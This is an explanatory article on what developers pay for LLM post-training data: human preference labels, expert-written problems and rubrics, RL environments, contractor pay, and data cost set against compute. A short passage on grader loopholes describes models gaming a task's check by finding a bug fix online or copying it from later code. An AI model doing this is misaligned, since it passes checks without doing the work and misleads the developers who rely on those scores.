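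Teams with less money gave up human comparisons too. The Cognitive Revolution's *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM Post-Training* describes these comparisons as too expensive for the Allen Institute for AI, which Lambert joined after Hugging Face. The institute bought no human data for its Tülu 3 models, but Lambert estimates that the project still cost more than $1 million.

The largest developers have kept buying human preference data. Lambert reports that they still regard it as a competitive advantage, even though academic studies often find that AI feedback performs about as well. He estimates that Meta's post-training for Llama 3.1 cost more than $50 million and used about as much preference data as Llama 2's. NVIDIA combines human comparisons from the vendor Scale AI with AI feedback. The exact mix of human and AI feedback used for the newest models is not public.

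Human labels can be worth their higher price partly because people and models make different kinds of mistakes. Lambert describes human comparisons as noisy but low in bias, and AI comparisons as consistent but biased. Collecting more human labels can average out random errors, while collecting more labels from one model repeats the same bias, such as a preference for its own style of answer. Some researchers therefore send the difficult cases to people and the rest to a model.

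This changes the average price of human labels as well as their number. If a developer has a model label the comparisons that take a person two minutes and has people label those that take ten, the average human comparison costs more even if hourly pay stays the same. Beyond comparisons, Lambert says, developers now pay people mainly to write prompts, which determine the range of topics a model is trained on, and to set tasks that are still difficult for the best models.

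## Expert-written problems and agent tasks, 2024 to 2026

Developers pay hundreds or thousands of dollars for a task that is still difficult for the best models, compared with $5 to $20 for a human comparison. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 talk *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, said buyers began moving from crowd workers to engineers, lawyers, doctors and bankers around 2024, and he described prices in the new market. Foody knows what customers pay, but his audience included potential customers.

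### What developers buy

The simplest product is a hard problem with a checked answer, usually in mathematics or science. The grader only has to compare the model's final answer with the correct one.

Many kinds of professional work, such as legal memos and slide decks, have no single right answer. For these, a specialist writes a prompt and a rubric, a detailed list of criteria that a good response must meet. Some projects also ask for an ideal response. *You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026), a feature in The Verge based on interviews with more than 30 workers, describes a Mercor project in which hundreds of people wrote all three, taking several hours per task.

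A task in an RL environment needs more preparation because someone has to build the setting first. In Mercor's legal example, lawyers from large firms outline a case based on a real project, along with the emails, messages and files it would involve. AI tools help write the documents, which Mercor loads into a copy of Google's office software. The lawyers then write questions about the case, such as how large one company's liability could be, and a rubric for each question. Some Mercor teams spend days role-playing a fictional company to produce a hundred or more documents, and a separate team writes the tasks.

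Two public test sets paid for expert questions in other ways. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, paid its writers a base fee plus bonuses that depended partly on whether other specialists could answer the question and skilled non-specialists could not. Humanity's Last Exam, a broader set, offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. That averages $200 across the 2,500 questions in the final set, although most of them won nothing. Both sets are for testing models, not training them, and a prize isn't a wage, so the $200 average is only loosely comparable to the price of a training task.

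### Where the hours go

Many projects accept only tasks that current models fail, and finding such a task by trial and error often takes longer than writing it. Dzieza interviewed a linguist who submitted three or four rubrics a week until late 2025, when the models began to answer even his questions about obscure theories and Indigenous languages. After that, he was lucky to finish one a week. If he worked the same hours as before, each accepted rubric took three to four times as much labour, with no change in his hourly rate.

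A task can also be too hard. Training compares several attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing if they all fail. Some of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted the model to succeed in at least 2 to 3% of attempts. At 2%, a batch of 64 attempts has a 27% chance of containing no success. Foody's ideal task is easier, one that the model fails at first but solves once or twice in 16 attempts.

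If every attempt at a task fails, the task may be impossible, perhaps because the question leaves out a necessary fact. A second specialist can rule this out by solving the task without seeing the answer. This check takes as long as the task, so it is cheap for a short physics problem and expensive for a week-long engineering job.

The last step is to close loopholes in the grader. A model asked to fix a bug might find the solution online or copy the fix from a later version of the code. One founder told Barber and Denain that it takes "many many iterations" to stop this. For rubrics, Mercor has a model attempt the task ten times, then reviewers and AI tools check whether the scores match the quality of the work.

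Some coding tasks avoid most of this labour. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes how the SWE-rebench project made tasks automatically from public code. The project started with 450,000 changes programmers had proposed and kept those that made at least one failing test pass without breaking other tests. This and other filters left 21,336 tasks, or 4.7%. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from public code to train its V3.2 model. The prices below are for tasks that people write, so they overstate the average cost of all the tasks a model trains on.

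### Prices per task and per environment

People at environment companies and AI developers told Barber and Denain that a task usually costs $200 to $2,000. A few especially complex software tasks cost $20,000. One researcher had seen contracts of $300,000 to $500,000, enough for 150 to 2,500 tasks at the usual prices.

Exclusivity could account for much of the tenfold price range. If it raises the price four to five times, a task that sells for $400 without exclusivity would cost $1,600 to $2,000 with it. The interviewees didn't say whether their range was for exclusive or non-exclusive deals.

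The environment can cost more than the tasks. Kourabi and Patel report that a copy of a website costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned a price of about $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack, the workplace messaging app. The table shows how much this adds to the cost of each task.

| Tasks in the environment | Copied website ($20,000) | Complex product ($300,000) |
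|---|---|---|
| 10 | $2,000 | $30,000 |
| 100 | $200 | $3,000 |
| 500 | $40 | $600 |

A buyer who pays $500 each for 100 tasks in the $300,000 product spends $3,500 per task, 86% of it on the environment. With 500 tasks, the cost per task falls to $1,100. Developers also keep environments for later models, and adding new tasks to an old environment lowers the cost per task further.

### Advertised pay and actual pay

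Worker pay provides a check on these prices, but advertised rates vary widely. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* collects advertisements from the job boards of companies that hire AI trainers. In early December 2026, the median rate for mathematics and science jobs open to US residents was $90 an hour. For law, medicine and finance, the median was $300 at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. PYMNTS reports advertised rates of $400 for attorneys, $170 for physicists and up to $120 for software engineers.

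Mercor's revenue and hours give a rough idea of what its workers receive. Foody said that its experts worked 2.5 million hours in the second quarter of 2026. The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* puts revenue for the first half of the year at $614 million. Revenue was growing, so the second quarter probably brought in at least half of that, or $307 million. It can't have brought in much more than $500 million, which is three months at June's pace. Contractors receive about two-thirds of revenue, so average pay was between $82 and $133 an hour. The true figure is probably near the bottom of that range, because $500 million in the second quarter would leave only $114 million for the first.

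Pay varies widely around this average. Dzieza describes a Mercor project that paid about 5,000 people $21 an hour to tag Instagram videos for Meta. Mercor ended it early and invited them to do the same job for $16 an hour. If the 2.5 million "expert hours" leave out work like this, the estimate of experts' pay is too high, because the contractors' share of revenue also includes pay for that work.

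Few contractors work full time. *The work of helping AI destroy work* (The Star, 2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day. That averages about $133 each a day, or 60 to 100 minutes of work at the average rates above.

### Checking the price of a task

The other input is the supplier's share, for which the best available figure is Mercor's 33% gross margin. *揭秘Mercor* (周, 2026) repeats this figure from the same financial documents. It covers only one company, and Mercor's margin may vary by product.

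The hours per task in the table come from two examples. Dzieza interviewed a retail specialist whose time allowance fell from eight hours per task to five and then to three and a half. Foody gives the example of a task that takes ten hours at $150 an hour. The prices are the labour cost divided by 0.67, which gives a 33% margin. The $50 and $90 pay rates are assumptions.

| Pay per hour | Hours per task | Labour | Price |
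|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 3.5 | $175 | $261 |
| $90 | 3.5 | $315 | $470 |
| $90 | 8 | $720 | $1,075 |
| $150 | 10 | $1,500 | $2,239 |

These prices nearly match the range that Barber and Denain found, so $200 to $2,000 is believable for tasks that take a few hours to about a day. A $20,000 task would pay for 149 hours at $90, or nearly four weeks of full-time work. If the hours cover only the writer's work, review would add to the totals.

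The retail specialist probably worked more hours than she was paid for. To meet the shorter targets, she turned off her time-tracking software and asked chatbots for help, which Mercor forbids. Another worker turned off the tracker while reading instructions and kept working unpaid when he ran over. If a task takes five hours and the worker bills three and a half, a $90 hourly rate works out to $63.

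Dzieza explains that this happens because the vendor gives the developer a cost estimate, but the developer changes its requirements after seeing the first batch, and the tasks take longer than planned. The vendor then cuts pay or pushes people to work faster. The price of a task can therefore stay the same even when it takes more work.

Prices could also rise without workers earning more. Mercor expects its gross margin to reach 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030, according to 茄子. At those margins, a customer would pay $2,778 for $1,500 of labour in 2027 and $3,409 in 2030. The margin forecasts are for investors and may partly reflect sales of the same dataset to several customers, which raise the margin without raising the price. Large customers can avoid the margin by hiring people directly, as Kourabi and Patel say OpenAI has started to do.

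### Should spending on tasks follow compute?

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, predicted in August 2025 that developers would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task. They wrote it for Mechanize, a company that builds and sells such tasks, so they had a commercial interest in the conclusion. Their argument starts with the cost of the computing power, or compute, that a task uses in training:

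- one attempt: 500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens = $7.50
- one training run: $7.50 × 64 attempts = $480
- five training runs: $480 × 5 = $2,400.

The $15 is the price customers paid for output from xAI's Grok 4, and the figure of 64 attempts comes from DeepSeek's R1 model. The 500,000 tokens were a forecast. Attempts at the hardest tasks averaged about 100,000 tokens at the time, and their length was growing about fivefold a year. At 100,000 tokens per attempt, five runs cost $480, so Erdil and colleagues thought paying much less than $500 for a task was already wasteful.

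They argue that it makes no sense to save money on a task and then spend $2,400 on compute to train on it. Suppose a developer can buy a task for $100 or a better one for $2,000. With compute included, the totals are $2,500 and $4,400, so the better task is worth buying if it improves the model at least 1.76 times as much. If compute cost only $240 per task, the better one would have to improve the model about 6.6 times as much. The argument therefore depends heavily on the compute estimate.

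That estimate may be too high. The $15 is a retail price, and if running the model costs a third as much, the lifetime compute cost falls to $800. Erdil and colleagues reply that a developer could have sold the same computing capacity at the retail price, but that holds only if enough customers would have bought it. Many training tasks are also much shorter than 500,000 tokens, although difficult coding tasks can take millions.

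Even if the compute estimate is right, developers shouldn't necessarily spend as much on the task as on the compute. Good tasks and compute can each make the other more valuable while the best split is still one dollar on tasks for every ten on compute. Compute is also easier to buy in bulk than good tasks are. Barber and Denain's interviewees said the main obstacle to growth was keeping quality high while managing more task writers. A sceptic could reasonably expect a typical task to cost a few hundred dollars, about a tenth of the Mechanize forecast.

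By early 2026, the usual range of $200 to $2,000 was still below "a few thousand". Foody later gave higher figures. He cited $2,000 as an example of what customers pay for a legal task in an environment, and said Mercor's prices run from $50 to $10,000.

His $2,000 is probably above the average price, though. He also said that certain leading developers might buy 50,000 tasks a month. At $2,000 each, two such customers would spend $200 million a month, more than the $167 million that Mercor earned from all its customers in June. So either only one customer buys that many or the average price is lower. The forecast seems right for complex professional tasks but too high for typical ones.

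Foody also described a training run in which the tasks probably cost more than the compute. Mercor used about $500,000 of compute, or about $278 per task, to train GLM 4.7, an openly available Chinese model, on 1,800 tasks. The model's score on corporate law rose from 4.7% to 26.6%. At $2,000 each, the tasks would have cost $3.6 million, about seven times as much as the compute. But this was a small run on an existing model, and a leading developer would probably spend far more on compute per task.

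### Does human data cost more than compute?

In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang compared the combined 2024 revenues of the main data vendors with the cost of the compute used to train six leading models released that year, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The revenues were 3.1 times the compute cost.

The revenues in this comparison include everything the vendors sold that year, for any model or experiment, but the compute covers only each model's final training run. It leaves out failed runs, research experiments and unreleased models. The revenues are also uncertain. Zhu and Kang quote about $870 million for Scale AI in 2024, while Kourabi and Patel put it above $1.4 billion, which would raise the ratio.

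Zhu and Kang also give figures for two individual models. MiniMax-M1, a Chinese model, used about 140,000 training examples and $500,000 of compute. At $100 per example, the data would cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the compute. SkyRL-SQL, which writes database queries, used 600 examples and $360 of compute. At the same rate, its data would cost $60,000, or 167 times as much as the compute.

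The $100 is an assumption, but human data would cost more than compute at any price above $3.57 per example for MiniMax-M1 and 60 cents for SkyRL-SQL. The bigger problem is that the calculation prices every example as if a person had made it. Zhu and Kang say their figure for MiniMax-M1 is what human labelling would cost, as opposed to taking the answers from another model, so it doesn't show what the developer spent.

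Barber and Denain reach the opposite conclusion because they count all research and development compute. They cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on it in 2026. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion over a year on RL environments, which would be about 5% of OpenAI's figure. Anthropic is smaller, so the percentage would be higher relative to its own compute spending, but compute would still cost far more.

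Both conclusions can be true. By the Mechanize figures, a $1,000 task costs about twice as much as the $480 of compute used on it in the final training run, but less than half as much as the $2,400 of compute used on it over five runs.
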